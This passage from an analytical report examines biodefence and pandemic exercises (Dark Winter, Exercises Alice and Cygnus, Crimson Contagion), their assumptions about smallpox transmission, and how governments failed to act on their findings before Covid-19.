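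The two accounts differ slightly on leadership. Inglesby and colleagues list leadership and decision-making among the problems that TOPOFF revealed. Hoffman and Norton, who were judging their own department's exercise, thought the lines of authority were clear but decisions took too long. The conference calls had too many participants to be efficient, and each agency preferred to stay in its own command centre. Both accounts may be right, since officials can know who has the authority to issue an order and still take too long debating whether to issue it.

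Colorado was fairly well placed legally because two months earlier it had passed a law on bioterrorism and pandemic influenza, which created the governor's committee. Hoffman and Norton found the law extremely useful and urged other states to check their own laws.

The federal government ran a second TOPOFF in 2003, again simulating a plague outbreak, this time in Chicago. Critics complained that participants knew too much in advance, including the precise timing of events, according to CIDRAP News' *Multistate exercise tests response to biological, radiological attacks*.

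### Dark Winter: smallpox and the National Security Council

Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, who had written about TOPOFF, were among the main designers of Dark Winter. John Hamre of CSIS had the idea for the exercise, and an Oklahoma City memorial institute for the prevention of terrorism paid for it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, former senator Sam Nunn played the president, James Woolsey played the director of central intelligence, a job he had once held, and Frank Keating, the serving governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five journalists asked the questions at the mock press conference.

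The players met at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001 for what was essentially a tabletop exercise, though its organisers also called it a war game. Their three meetings covered two weeks of an imaginary December 2002. The figures below come from the exercise's script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001). The account of the players' decisions comes mainly from CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), which summarises the organisers' analysis, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby's *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002).

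| Date in the scenario | Situation | Vaccine left | Players' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City and 30 suspected cases in three states | 12 million doses | Vaccinate patients' contacts and key workers in the affected states, reserve some doses for the military, and inform the public fully |
| 15 December | 2,000 cases and 300 deaths, in 15 states | 1.25 million doses | Start a crash production programme, accept Russian vaccine and appeal for public cooperation |
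| 22 December | 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths (200 of them from the vaccine), in 25 states | None for at least four weeks | Discuss containment and retaliation until the exercise ends |

The vaccine shortage dominated the first meeting. Keating wanted to promise a dose to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours. The defence secretary wanted to vaccinate all 2.3 million military personnel, but Nunn later told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had refused. The players chose ring vaccination (vaccinating the people around each patient). The advisers estimated that this would leave 8.9 million doses.

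Six days later, nearly all the vaccine doses were gone. The players learned at their second meeting that the government, under political pressure, had sent a million doses to each of the three states attacked and half a million to each of 12 affected states, nine million in total. The players had not met to decide on this. This part of the scenario was plausible, since governors probably would demand vaccine. But the exercise cannot show whether a real president would have stuck to ring vaccination, or whether it would have worked.

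By then the players were arguing about who could restrict people's movements. According to a memo to the attorney general, public health law was mainly a state matter. The federal health secretary could issue regulations that would probably allow quarantine, but nobody had issued any, and the limits of martial law were unclear. Texas then closed its border with Oklahoma to anyone without proof of vaccination. CIDRAP News reports that some players favoured sealing off whole areas without at first understanding what that would involve, and that Keating objected that the president would turn states into "leper colonies".

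Communication with the public went more smoothly at first because the players quickly agreed to say what they knew. But they still had to explain why most people would get no vaccine, while news reports described riots at vaccination sites and fake cures on the internet. Nunn concluded that the government could not force 300 million people to cooperate and would need their trust.

The source of the attack remained uncertain throughout the exercise. A defector blamed Iraq, and intelligence officials considered the claim highly credible but had no forensic evidence. Anonymous letters threatened further attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf. The president's advisers asked how certain the government would have to be before it retaliated. That question is still difficult for any exercise about a deliberate outbreak.

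The organisers drew seven lessons, including that leaders did not understand biological attacks, that hospitals could not handle mass casualties and that federal and state powers might conflict. They based these on the players' comments, decisions and later public statements. O'Toole recalled a deputy defence secretary admitting he had felt tentative for the first three-quarters of the exercise, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh medical school's magazine. But most of the players were stand-ins, so their hesitation did not show how the serving cabinet would have coped.

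### The vaccine stockpile and the vaccination campaign

Before Dark Winter, the government had already ordered 40 million new doses of smallpox vaccine, with the first deliveries due in 2004, according to a slide shown to the players. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also gave local health departments $40 million a year to prepare for bioterrorism, according to Andrew Lakoff's *Unprepared*. O'Toole thought this was far too little. She was already arguing that the country lacked essential drugs and vaccines and that politicians knew little about controlling infectious disease, and Dark Winter's lessons repeat both points. The points may well be correct, but the people who already believed them designed the exercise, briefed the players and wrote up the results.

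The exercise had little immediate effect. Nunn told a House hearing in July 2001 that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency", but Pitt Med says that few people heard about Dark Winter at first and most of those were not very alarmed. After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, which O'Toole and others gave him that month. According to the magazine, the government ordered new vaccine within the week. By March 2002 a manufacturer was under contract to produce 209 million doses, about five times the original order. The stockpile later reached 300 million.

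Most likely, the September attacks created the urgency and Dark Winter helped direct it towards smallpox, since the hijackings themselves gave no reason to buy smallpox vaccine. If the magazine has the dates right, the first new order also came before the country learned of the anthrax letters in October. Those letters made 22 people ill and killed five, and they probably did more than any exercise to make a large purchase politically easy. However, *Pitt Med* was writing about a team that its university had just recruited, and the government might have enlarged the contract without the briefing.

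Dark Winter had a weaker connection to the vaccination campaign. On 13 December 2002, three months before the invasion of Iraq, the White House announced plans to require vaccination for about half a million military personnel and offer it to about half a million health workers. When the campaign ended in June 2003, only 38,257 civilian health workers had received the vaccine, less than 8% of the target. Several hospitals refused to take part because they doubted an attack was likely and feared the live virus in the vaccine could infect vulnerable patients. The CDC also reported more than 50 heart complications.

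Dark Winter could not have predicted this because its scenario began after the attack, when crowds were fighting over vaccine. The players therefore never had to persuade healthy nurses to accept a risky injection when no one in the world had smallpox.

### The dispute over transmission

Dark Winter's best-known figure is a projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths. The designers assumed that the attackers had infected 3,000 people and that each patient would infect ten others. If R is the number of people each patient infects, and it stays the same throughout, then:

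new cases in generation n = 3,000 × R^(n − 1)

With R at 10, the second generation has 30,000 cases, the third 300,000 and the fourth 3 million. The designers took the figure of 10 from European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. A slide at the first meeting gave the players a higher historical range of 13 to 20.

Other researchers used or found much lower values. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), a study largely by CDC scientists, assumed that each patient would infect three others. A National Academies report concluded that a patient seldom infected as many as five people, even in the seasons when smallpox seemed to spread most easily. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a systematic review of outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, found a median of two in the first generation. Most of those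 outbreaks had fewer than five cases.

| People infected by each patient | Basis for the figure | New cases in the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dark Winter | 3,000,000 |
| 5 | A level that patients seldom reached, according to the National Academies | 375,000 |
| 3 | Meltzer and colleagues | 81,000 |
| 2 | Median in *Transmission patterns of smallpox* | 24,000 |

J. Michael Lane, who had run the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, objected to a different part of the scenario. He told Scientific American that by the time smallpox patients can infect others, they usually feel so ill that they are already in bed. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate them effectively. He preferred to vaccinate about 40,000 first responders in advance and then only the contacts of patients. The 2003 campaign unintentionally ended up vaccinating close to that number.

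The organisers replied that their assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". They also argued that the past was a poor guide, because no smallpox outbreak had ever occurred in a population so crowded, mobile and unvaccinated. This second argument had some merit, since vaccination had limited many of the European outbreaks, and in the worst one in the review the first patient infected 38 people. *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss et al., 2004), whose co-authors include O'Toole and Inglesby, went further and argued that policymakers had underestimated what a competent attack, possibly with an engineered virus, could do.

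Ten is therefore a defensible worst case for the first generation, when doctors may not yet recognise the disease, but it is much harder to defend for three generations in a row. By the second, the whole country would know about the outbreak, patients would be isolated and many people would avoid crowds. The script's own news reports describe deserted shopping malls.

In a later exercise, Atlantic Storm, terrorists attack several European and North American cities with smallpox. Its list of assumptions, hosted by the organisers' successor at Johns Hopkins, the Center for Health Security, has each patient in the first generation infect three people and each patient in the second infect only 0.25, so the outbreak shrinks. These lower figures do not necessarily mean that Dark Winter's figure of ten was wrong, because governments had much more vaccine by then.

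### How an assumption becomes a finding

The slide with the 3 million projection carried a note that the numbers were "highly speculative". According to CIDRAP News, the advisers told the players that they expected to contain the epidemic, and presented the 3 million figure as a worst case in which no more vaccine arrived and broad containment measures proved impossible. Accounts of the exercise soon omitted these qualifications. Nunn told the Senate that "our health experts" had said cases would increase tenfold every two to three weeks. The director of Harvard's Belfer Center later opened a policy paper with the million deaths and called Dark Winter "just one demonstration of the destructive potential of a biological attack".

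Dark Winter's figure of a million deaths came from multiplying 3,000 initial cases by ten three times and assuming that about a third of the patients would die. Nothing the players did could have confirmed or refuted it. The exercise did show that experienced officials were unsure who could order a quarantine and disagreed about who should get scarce vaccine. They would probably have had the same trouble if each patient had infected three people instead of ten.

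The case for a large stockpile doesn't depend on the high figure either. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that an attack infecting 100 people would lead to 4,200 cases if each patient infected three others and the response began after 30 days. In past outbreaks, health authorities had vaccinated a median of 2,155 people per case, so 4,200 cases would require about 9 million doses. If each patient infected only two others, 3.3 million doses would be enough, even if the response began 15 days later. Dark Winter's attackers infected 3,000 people rather than 100, and scaling up the higher estimate to match gives roughly 270 million doses. This calculation is crude, because many patients would share the same contacts, but it suggests that the size of the attack could justify the purchase without an extreme rate of spread.

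Vaccinating people before an attack is a harder decision, because the vaccine will certainly injure some of them and the attack may never happen. The benefit depends on how likely an attack is, which Dark Winter did not examine, and on how far smallpox would spread before doctors could contain it. A government that treated the 3 million cases as a finding would overestimate the benefit of vaccinating early.

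Planners can reduce this problem by trying several values for an uncertain number before they settle on a script. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* recommends such sensitivity analyses, which identify the unknowns that most affect the result. If a government runs out of vaccine whether each patient infects three people or ten, the shortage is a more reliable finding than the death toll. The after-action report should also list the main assumptions separately from what the players did.

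An AI scenario needs even more care, because planners have no past outbreaks to use in estimating how much an AI system would help an attacker. If they write a script in which AI saved the attackers a year of work, they can test how the government copes with a year's less warning, but they can't cite the exercise as evidence that AI would save that much time.

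## Exercises Alice and Cygnus in Britain, and what was done with their findings

In 2016, Britain ran Exercise Alice, about a coronavirus, and Exercise Cygnus, about influenza. Officials got accurate warnings from both, but much of the work that should have followed was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

Most of the evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, whose chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, could compel ministers and officials to hand over documents and testify. Her *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that British governments had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, and had done too little about the problems these identified.

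### Warnings from earlier exercises

By 2016, officials had been recording similar problems for 13 years. The examples below come from Hallett's list of past exercises.

| Exercise | Imagined outbreak | What officials recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, England and Wales, June 2003 | SARS, a coronavirus disease | Concerns about staffing, intensive care beds, protective equipment and contact tracing, and the need for a care homes strategy |
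| Goliath, Northern Ireland, December 2003 | SARS | Too little discussion of how to prevent the disease from spreading |
| Winter Willow, whole UK, early 2007 | Pandemic influenza | Difficulty in meeting a surge in demand for masks and antibiotics |
| An earlier Cygnus exercise, Wales, October 2014 | Pandemic influenza | Doubts about whether private care homes had good enough plans |
| Ebola surge exercise, England, March 2015 | Ebola | Specialist centres confident of handling one patient, but not several at once |

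Winter Willow was a large exercise, with more than 5,000 participants. Officials also had evidence from real outbreaks that would be useful in any outbreak of an unfamiliar disease. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that countries with serious SARS outbreaks had controlled them through contact tracing, quarantine and isolation at home, without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment.

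### Exercise Alice

In Exercise Alice, a tabletop exercise held in London on 15 February 2016, officials discussed how England would handle a large outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a severe coronavirus disease. The Department of Health commissioned it because the chief medical officer had raised concerns about the country's readiness. The department took part with NHS England, which oversees England's health service, and Public Health England, then the national public health agency. Officials from Wales and Scotland observed.

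The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. With numbers that small, health workers could still hope to find everyone at risk, so participants spent much of their time on containment. They concluded that hospitals would need trained staff, beds and plenty of protective equipment from the start, and some suggested using pandemic stockpiles. Participants also noted that hospitals had improved infection control after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but that the changes had not yet become routine.

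South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. Participants asked whether England should force people into quarantine or rely on them to isolate themselves, whether hotels could house them, and what the law allowed. One suggested compromise was to ask people to stay at home and offer them daily contact with a health specialist.

The exercise ended with 12 actions, which included developing a MERS test with a plan to increase testing capacity, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to give each action an owner, but Hallett found that it never did. Christopher Wormald, who became the department's most senior civil servant that May, told the inquiry that officials had only partly pursued some of the actions. Nobody finished the paper on South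 Korea or the planning for quarantine.

The department also suspended a project on quarantine methods in East Asia as part of what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". The project was still suspended in 2020. That September, in a review of its performance, the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' methods might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

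### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus was a much larger, functional exercise. From 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people took part, including staff from 13 government departments, the health service, the devolved governments, six prisons and eight local resilience forums (partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies). They worked from their usual offices where possible and prepared reports for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, chaired one of the two ministerial meetings.

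Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published version of the official Cygnus report, shows how much participants could prepare. Planners shared the draft scenario nine months ahead, and several local forums held workshops on it. In August, health officials rehearsed an earlier stage of the same outbreak in a tabletop exercise called Cygnet. Even so, local groups used at least three sets of figures during Cygnus, all of which modellers had generated from the same data. Some forums reported being in control while others described a near catastrophe, and the department collecting their reports struggled to form a coherent picture.

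In the scenario, a new influenza virus emerged abroad in June. The exercise began in the seventh week of Britain's response, as the epidemic approached its peak. The government had ordered a vaccine but did not yet have any. Up to half the population might fall ill, and 200,000 to 400,000 people might die, though another passage in the report gives a figure of around 450,000.

The higher estimate is based on a fatality rate of 1.5%, which the planners had lowered from their worst-case figure of 2.5% because Britain had a stockpile of antiviral drugs. At 2.5%, the same number of infections would cause about 750,000 deaths. A government facing a new coronavirus or a designed pathogen might not have a drug that worked, so the scenario was less severe in this respect than it looked.

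The late start also removed some of the hardest decisions. In the script, officials had stopped giving preventive treatment to patients' households three weeks earlier, and government advice was to keep schools open. Players therefore never had to decide whether to try to stop the pandemic in its early weeks, when a delay of a few days can multiply the number of cases.

### What Cygnus revealed

Public Health England judged the government's command structures to be sound, but found that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Others were only informal arrangements, and many local officials relied on their memories of the mild 2009 influenza pandemic.

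To increase hospital capacity, the health service proposed moving patients into social care, which includes care homes and help for people in their own homes. Local officials doubted that social care could take them, and could not accurately count the available places because private companies provided much of the care. The report suggested contracting with hotel chains, reopening closed facilities and bringing back retired nurses, all of which would have taken time to arrange.

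NHS England had also drafted proposals for population triage, which would ration treatment during an overwhelming emergency. Hunt told the inquiry that he had refused to approve emptying the country's intensive care beds, which officials said would save more lives. His account is hard to reconcile with the Cygnus report, which describes the introduction of population triage as the exercise's key policy decision. Either way, it was important that a serving minister took part, because a stand-in could have approved the plan without having to imagine defending it in Parliament. Hunt's refusal led officials to write new procedures for such decisions.

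Communication with the public was another weakness. While local responders were running out of capacity, health officials posted a message saying Britain was well prepared for "Swan Flu" and had robust plans. They explained little about what triage would mean for patients. The scenario had no continuous live news coverage, and the report acknowledged that participants made unsupported assumptions about how the public would react.

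The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Exercise Cygnus*, a Cabinet Office briefing note, records that the devolved governments had been "comprehensively involved in the planning" and that two Welsh ministers took part. But those governments told the evaluators that they felt left out of some important decisions, including the release of one of the antiviral drugs.

Neither Alice nor Cygnus covered a new disease that had infected thousands of people but might still be slowed. Alice dealt with 50 cases that hospitals might contain, and Cygnus with an epidemic that nobody expected to contain. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had compared the two exercises and asked how to stop a disease between these extremes. Before Covid-19, no exercise in any part of the UK tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. A deliberate release of an AI-designed pathogen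 could easily cause the kind of outbreak that neither exercise covered, because it might infect many people at once.

### From 22 lessons to eight

The Cygnus report contained 22 lessons, worded in a way that made it easy to do nothing. One is only that more work should be done to help officials think about the issues that rationing treatment might raise. Another is that seven departments should together review the handling of excess deaths. None has a deadline. An introductory note merely suggests that organisations review the lessons to see whether further action is appropriate. The lessons were not yet an improvement plan by FEMA's standard, which requires an owner and a date for every corrective action.

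Ministers discussed Cygnus at a subcommittee of the National Security Council in February 2017. They agreed that the government should look at asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and consider more radical ways to control transmission. These sensible ideas went beyond the exercise, but Hallett found no reference at the meeting to the exercise's central conclusion that Britain's plans were inadequate. This may be partly because Public Health England did not sign the final report until July, although ministers and senior officials had taken part in the exercise.

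In March, the subcommittee set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, led jointly by the Cabinet Office and the health department. The board planned work on hospital capacity, social care, deaths, staff absence and emergency legislation, and expected to finish by early 2018. Its plan left out all three ideas that ministers had agreed in February to pursue.

The work soon fell behind. In August 2017, Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. In April 2018, ministers told colleagues that much had been achieved but more remained to be done, and promised another update in early 2019. Their subcommittee did not meet again after February 2017.

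Many of the remaining staff then moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Readiness Board did not meet for a year from November 2018. In January 2019, the emergency planning secretariat paused everything except no-deal preparations and a few essential activities. The board met once in November 2019 and next on 23 January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading in China.

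An official progress table from June 2020 shows that 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK. Hallett does not give a total for January, when the pandemic began, but she says officials had not yet finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care or reviewing the national pandemic strategy. They had drafted the legislation and done some work on managing deaths. Scotland had done better, with eight of its 22 lessons incomplete when Covid-19 arrived. Wales appears to have waited for the UK board to update the strategy, while Northern Ireland had moved its staff to Yellowhammer.

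### Who saw the reports

Public Health England sent the Cygnus report to participants and listed every local resilience forum as a recipient. But the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained a copy only after another organisation took legal action in 2020. Private care home providers and the Royal College of Nursing could not learn from the report either. The health service's plan relied on care homes to take its patients, but the people running them did not know that local officials had already doubted the plan would work.

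Newspapers brought Cygnus to public attention during the first months of Covid-19. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* summarised a *Sunday Telegraph* report that officials had considered the findings too sensitive to publish. In May, the *Guardian* article *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (Pegg, 2020) explained the findings and linked to a redacted copy of the report. A minister made a statement to Parliament about Cygnus in October, and the government's own redacted version of the report was online by early November, four years after the exercise.

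Exercise Alice took longer to become public. The Local Government Association told the inquiry that it had not heard of the exercise until autumn 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing quarantine might be important would have changed how councils planned. Publishing the findings might not have brought more staff or money, but it would have let councils and care homes start their own preparations and ask ministers what had been done about the rest.

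### Why officials did so little

Hallett traces part of the problem to the government's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011 and was built around influenza. Officials assumed it would also work for other diseases. Public Health England had a separate programme for dangerous diseases such as MERS, but planned for at most a few hundred cases. The two 2016 scenarios followed this division, so they were unlikely to test it.

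She also blames groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. In her view, officials, experts and ministers had wrongly agreed that Britain was well prepared, that planning for influenza was enough, and that they did not need to examine measures such as lockdowns in advance. Outside praise probably made it easier to believe that Britain was well prepared. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second in the world for preparedness and first for its ability to respond quickly to an epidemic.

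Advisers had little room to question these beliefs. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the government's advisory group for new respiratory viruses, said that ministers and officials filled its agendas with specific tasks, leaving no time to consider the unexpected. Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired the group, defended this arrangement because he thought a government committee should answer the questions it received. A committee that chooses its own subjects may indeed neglect the advice ministers need. But the arrangement left ministers and officials responsible for asking the right questions, and nobody had asked about a lockdown.

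Several senior witnesses, including Hunt and the former prime minister David Cameron, accepted that groupthink was partly to blame. Jenny Harries, the head of the agency that replaced Public Health England, rejected the idea, as did Claas Kirchhelle, a historian the inquiry had appointed as an expert. Kirchhelle was more worried that people had known about the weaknesses for years and not acted on the warnings.

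The evidence supports each explanation for a different part of the failure. Groupthink can explain why nobody designed an exercise about a fast-spreading coronavirus. It explains the unfinished Alice actions less convincingly, because the participants had thought of quarantine and testing and written them down. Those actions needed someone responsible for them and someone senior enough to notice when nothing happened.

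Britain had no body with that job. The emergency planning secretariat wrote guidance but did not inspect departments, and Hallett found that it did not know how prepared they were. Local organisations assessed themselves against voluntary standards. Ministers and officials also changed posts often, and their knowledge of past exercises left with them. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, said the Readiness Board had reassured him because it seemed to show that everything was in hand. The board stopped meeting four months after he arrived. Hallett's recommendations, including published action plans and outside red teams, are largely meant to make this kind of neglect harder.

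### The case for the defence

The government's first defence is that critics judged Cygnus by the wrong standard. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) explains that officials designed the exercise to test an influenza response under extreme conditions, not to cover other pandemics or ways to prevent widespread transmission. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected an influenza exercise to predict Covid-19, but it is a weaker defence of the whole programme, because no other exercise covered those subjects on a national scale.

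The department also said it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. This does not necessarily contradict the official table with 14 incomplete lessons, since work on a recommendation can begin and never finish. The department's statement would still have misled readers about how much was done.

Cygnus led to useful draft legislation. The exercise had shown that departments would need to relax many legal restrictions during a severe pandemic, so officials prepared a Pandemic Influenza Bill. The ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) says this work gave the government proposals that it could quickly adapt. The *Sunday Telegraph* report describes the draft as the basis of the Coronavirus Bill that the Commons passed in March 2020.

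Government lawyers could write a bill in advance, with help from other departments, and store it until it was needed. Expanding social care capacity required money every year and agreements with many private companies. That difference probably helps explain why the bill was finished and the work on social care was not.

Some former ministers argued that Yellowhammer had helped. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said that it had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Other witnesses pointed to larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. These benefits may well have been substantial, but they did not make up for the missing plans for care homes or quarantine. The Readiness Board had already missed its original deadline when preparations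 for a no-deal exit increased in the second half of 2018, and Hallett concluded that it would have finished late even without them.

She also believes that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on the lessons of past exercises. That seems likely, but the two 2016 exercises would have helped in different ways. Finishing the Cygnus work could have given hospitals and care homes better plans for a surge of patients, but not a system to test and trace large numbers of people. The unfinished Alice actions on testing and quarantine were closer to what Britain needed in January 2020, though officials would still have had to expand plans for 50 cases to cover many thousands.

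## Two exercises held just before Covid-19, in the United States and South Korea

The United States and South Korea each held an exercise on a new respiratory disease in 2019, only months or weeks before Covid-19. British officials had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus and the pandemic. The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, involved hundreds of organisations and ended in August with a long list of problems in law, funding and supplies. The Korean exercise brought together 22 people on 17 December and led mainly to a decision to develop one laboratory test. South Korea used that test to find its first Covid-19 patient 34 days after the exercise.

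### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion to prepare for emergencies that FEMA does not lead. Agencies regularly practise working under FEMA for hurricanes and earthquakes, but federal plans put HHS in charge of an influenza pandemic, and few people had rehearsed that on a large scale. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes four stages of the exercise.

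| Date in 2019 | Stage | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 January | Tabletop exercise | HHS staff |
| 10 April | Tabletop exercise | Chicago, Illinois, HHS and regional federal officials |
| 14–15 May | Seminar | The National Security Council, federal agencies and the places due to take part in August |
| 13–16 August | Functional exercise | Federal, state, local and tribal governments, hospitals and companies |

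Twelve states took part in the August exercise, along with 19 federal bodies, 87 hospitals, 74 local or regional health organisations, 15 Native American tribes and pueblos, and more than 100 private health-sector partners. The states were Arizona, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Illinois, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. More than 35 emergency centres opened for it, including those of HHS, FEMA and the CDC.

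In the scenario, tourists in China caught a new strain of H7N9, a bird influenza virus, and carried it home by air. The first American case appeared in Chicago, and the exercise began 47 days later in the scenario. By then the health secretary had declared an emergency and WHO had declared a pandemic. The government had also decided to give a stockpiled vaccine, which did not match the new strain, as a first dose to high-risk people and essential workers.

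Players received a forecast that 110 million Americans, about a third of the population, would fall ill, 7.7 million would go to hospital and 586,000 would die, or roughly one in every 190 who fell ill. These numbers were part of the script, like Dark Winter's million deaths. They were a projection of what was still to come, but they could be mistaken for the toll at 47 days because the *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020) gives them straight after mentioning the 47 days.

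Cygnus had also started late, at almost the same point in its outbreak, and the drawback here was similar. The virus had already been identified, so no laboratory had to work out what was making people ill. The after-action report mentions diagnostic tests mostly as another supply that might run short.

### Two agencies in charge

Senior officials had agreed in an earlier exercise that HHS would lead the response to a pandemic, but participants still disagreed about what that meant. Some thought HHS led everything, while others thought it led only on health and FEMA managed the wider consequences. The players followed the second interpretation, and state officials were then unsure whom to report to.

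The written rules left it unclear which department should lead. A 2016 presidential directive allowed a department such as HHS to lead, but gave it no way to assign work to other departments or pay them for it. A 2003 directive named the homeland security secretary as the lead.

On the first day, HHS sent the National Security Council a briefing that used a template it had developed with FEMA and the CDC. On the second day, FEMA sent its own briefing in its usual format, with some different information, and senior officials did not know which one to use. The two agencies also tracked requests in separate computer systems, so staff at FEMA's centre had to retype each health request into the HHS system, watch for an answer and retype the answer into FEMA's.

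Law enforcement staff, whose planned role included guarding the national medical stockpile and vaccine factories, had a similar problem. They asked HHS what missions to expect but did not receive enough detail to plan. The FBI is listed as a participant, but the simulated outbreak was natural, so nobody had to run a criminal investigation alongside the medical response. A deliberate attack would add that investigation to a response in which people already disagreed about who was in charge.

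### Money, supplies and the states

HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion for vaccines and other supplies as soon as anyone identified such a virus. Its emergency fund held little because Congress had rarely put money into it. A request to Congress for more could take more than two months, while in the scenario at most 47 days passed between the first case in Chicago and the declaration of a pandemic.

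FEMA had a disaster fund, but spending it required a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. The act's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics, and participants were unsure whether it could cover one. To slow the virus, the CDC advised states to delay reopening schools for six weeks, but states were less willing to do so until they knew that emergency money was coming. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week, and states also worried about children who relied on school meals.

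More money would not have solved the supply problem quickly. The United States could not make enough protective equipment, needles or syringes for a severe pandemic, and HHS expected other countries to keep their stocks for themselves. The Defense Production Act gives the president powers over private production in the interest of national defence. Participants were unsure whether they could use it to get medical supplies made, and were still unsure at the end of the exercise.

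States had trouble asking for help. They had no standard form for requesting medical supplies, so they wrote essay-style requests and sent them again when nobody acknowledged them. One state asked for ventilators and vaccine doses that it believed HHS had already allocated to it. HHS assessed the state's needs itself and refused, and the state had no plan for a refusal. Several states never got answers to their questions, even after the exercise controllers stepped in. Some state press officers missed national conference calls because neither HHS nor the CDC had their contact details.

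The exercise caused some of this confusion, as HHS acknowledges in its footnotes. It started on day 47 of the simulated pandemic, and by that point in a real one, officials would probably have worked out which conference calls to join. The CDC also did not use all its normal systems for sharing information. But the conflicting directives and missing contact details existed before the exercise began.

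Remote working went better at senior levels than at lower ones. When the National Security Council called a meeting at short notice, 24 of the 29 invited agencies joined online without serious technical trouble. Elsewhere, organisations had too few laptops, and their remote networks could support only a limited number of users.

### What happened to the findings

By October 2019, HHS had drafted its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019), which is marked "For Official Use Only". Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary whose office ran the exercise, dated his foreword 9 December, and the cover of the final version is dated January 2020. He encouraged partners in government and industry to read the whole report, but its handling instructions restricted it to people with a need to know and required them to keep it in a locked container.

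The exercise itself was not secret, since the City of Chicago (2019) had published slides listing its stages in September 2019. But the wider public probably learned of the findings only when *The New York Times* reported on the draft in March 2020. HHS released the final version in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

The 73 pages that HHS released contain dozens of recommendations but no deadlines, much like the Cygnus lessons. No one is assigned to carry out some of them, such as the recommendation to promote growth in domestic manufacturing of medical supplies. Others are quite precise, such as HHS's proposal for a $10 billion contingency fund and its suggestion that the national stockpile's managers could adopt FEMA's existing request form.

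HuffPost, citing the *Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. The report was dated January 2020, and no government could have built mask factories before the first American case later that month. But the administration could have adopted a form or corrected a contact list, and it could have started on those the previous August without waiting for the finished report.

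The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that weaknesses from earlier exercises and outbreaks "persisted during the COVID-19 response" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Officials told the auditors that they had felt underprepared. In a later review, GAO listed coordination, planning and information management among the long-standing problems. Crimson Contagion had exposed all three, but GAO looked at many exercises, so its conclusion does not show how closely events in 2020 followed this particular one.

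GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) offers a likely reason why problems kept returning. Federal agencies held 74 joint exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, but did not routinely work together to look for patterns in the results. The same weakness could appear in several exercises without any agency being responsible for noticing it.

Crimson Contagion did not cover one of the most damaging American failures, the lack of widespread early testing. In a *New York Times* article of 10 March 2020, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Sheri Fink and Mike Baker described repeated missed chances to test more widely when the outbreak would have been easier to contain. The exercise started on day 47, with the virus already identified, so it could hardly have revealed that weakness. The South Korean exercise, by contrast, started with patients whose illness nobody could explain.

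### South Korea after MERS

South Korea's disease agency, then called the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC), drew heavy public criticism for its handling of the 2015 MERS outbreak. Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the December exercise, said the motto after the outbreak was "never again", according to a Reuters report carried in RNZ's *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020).

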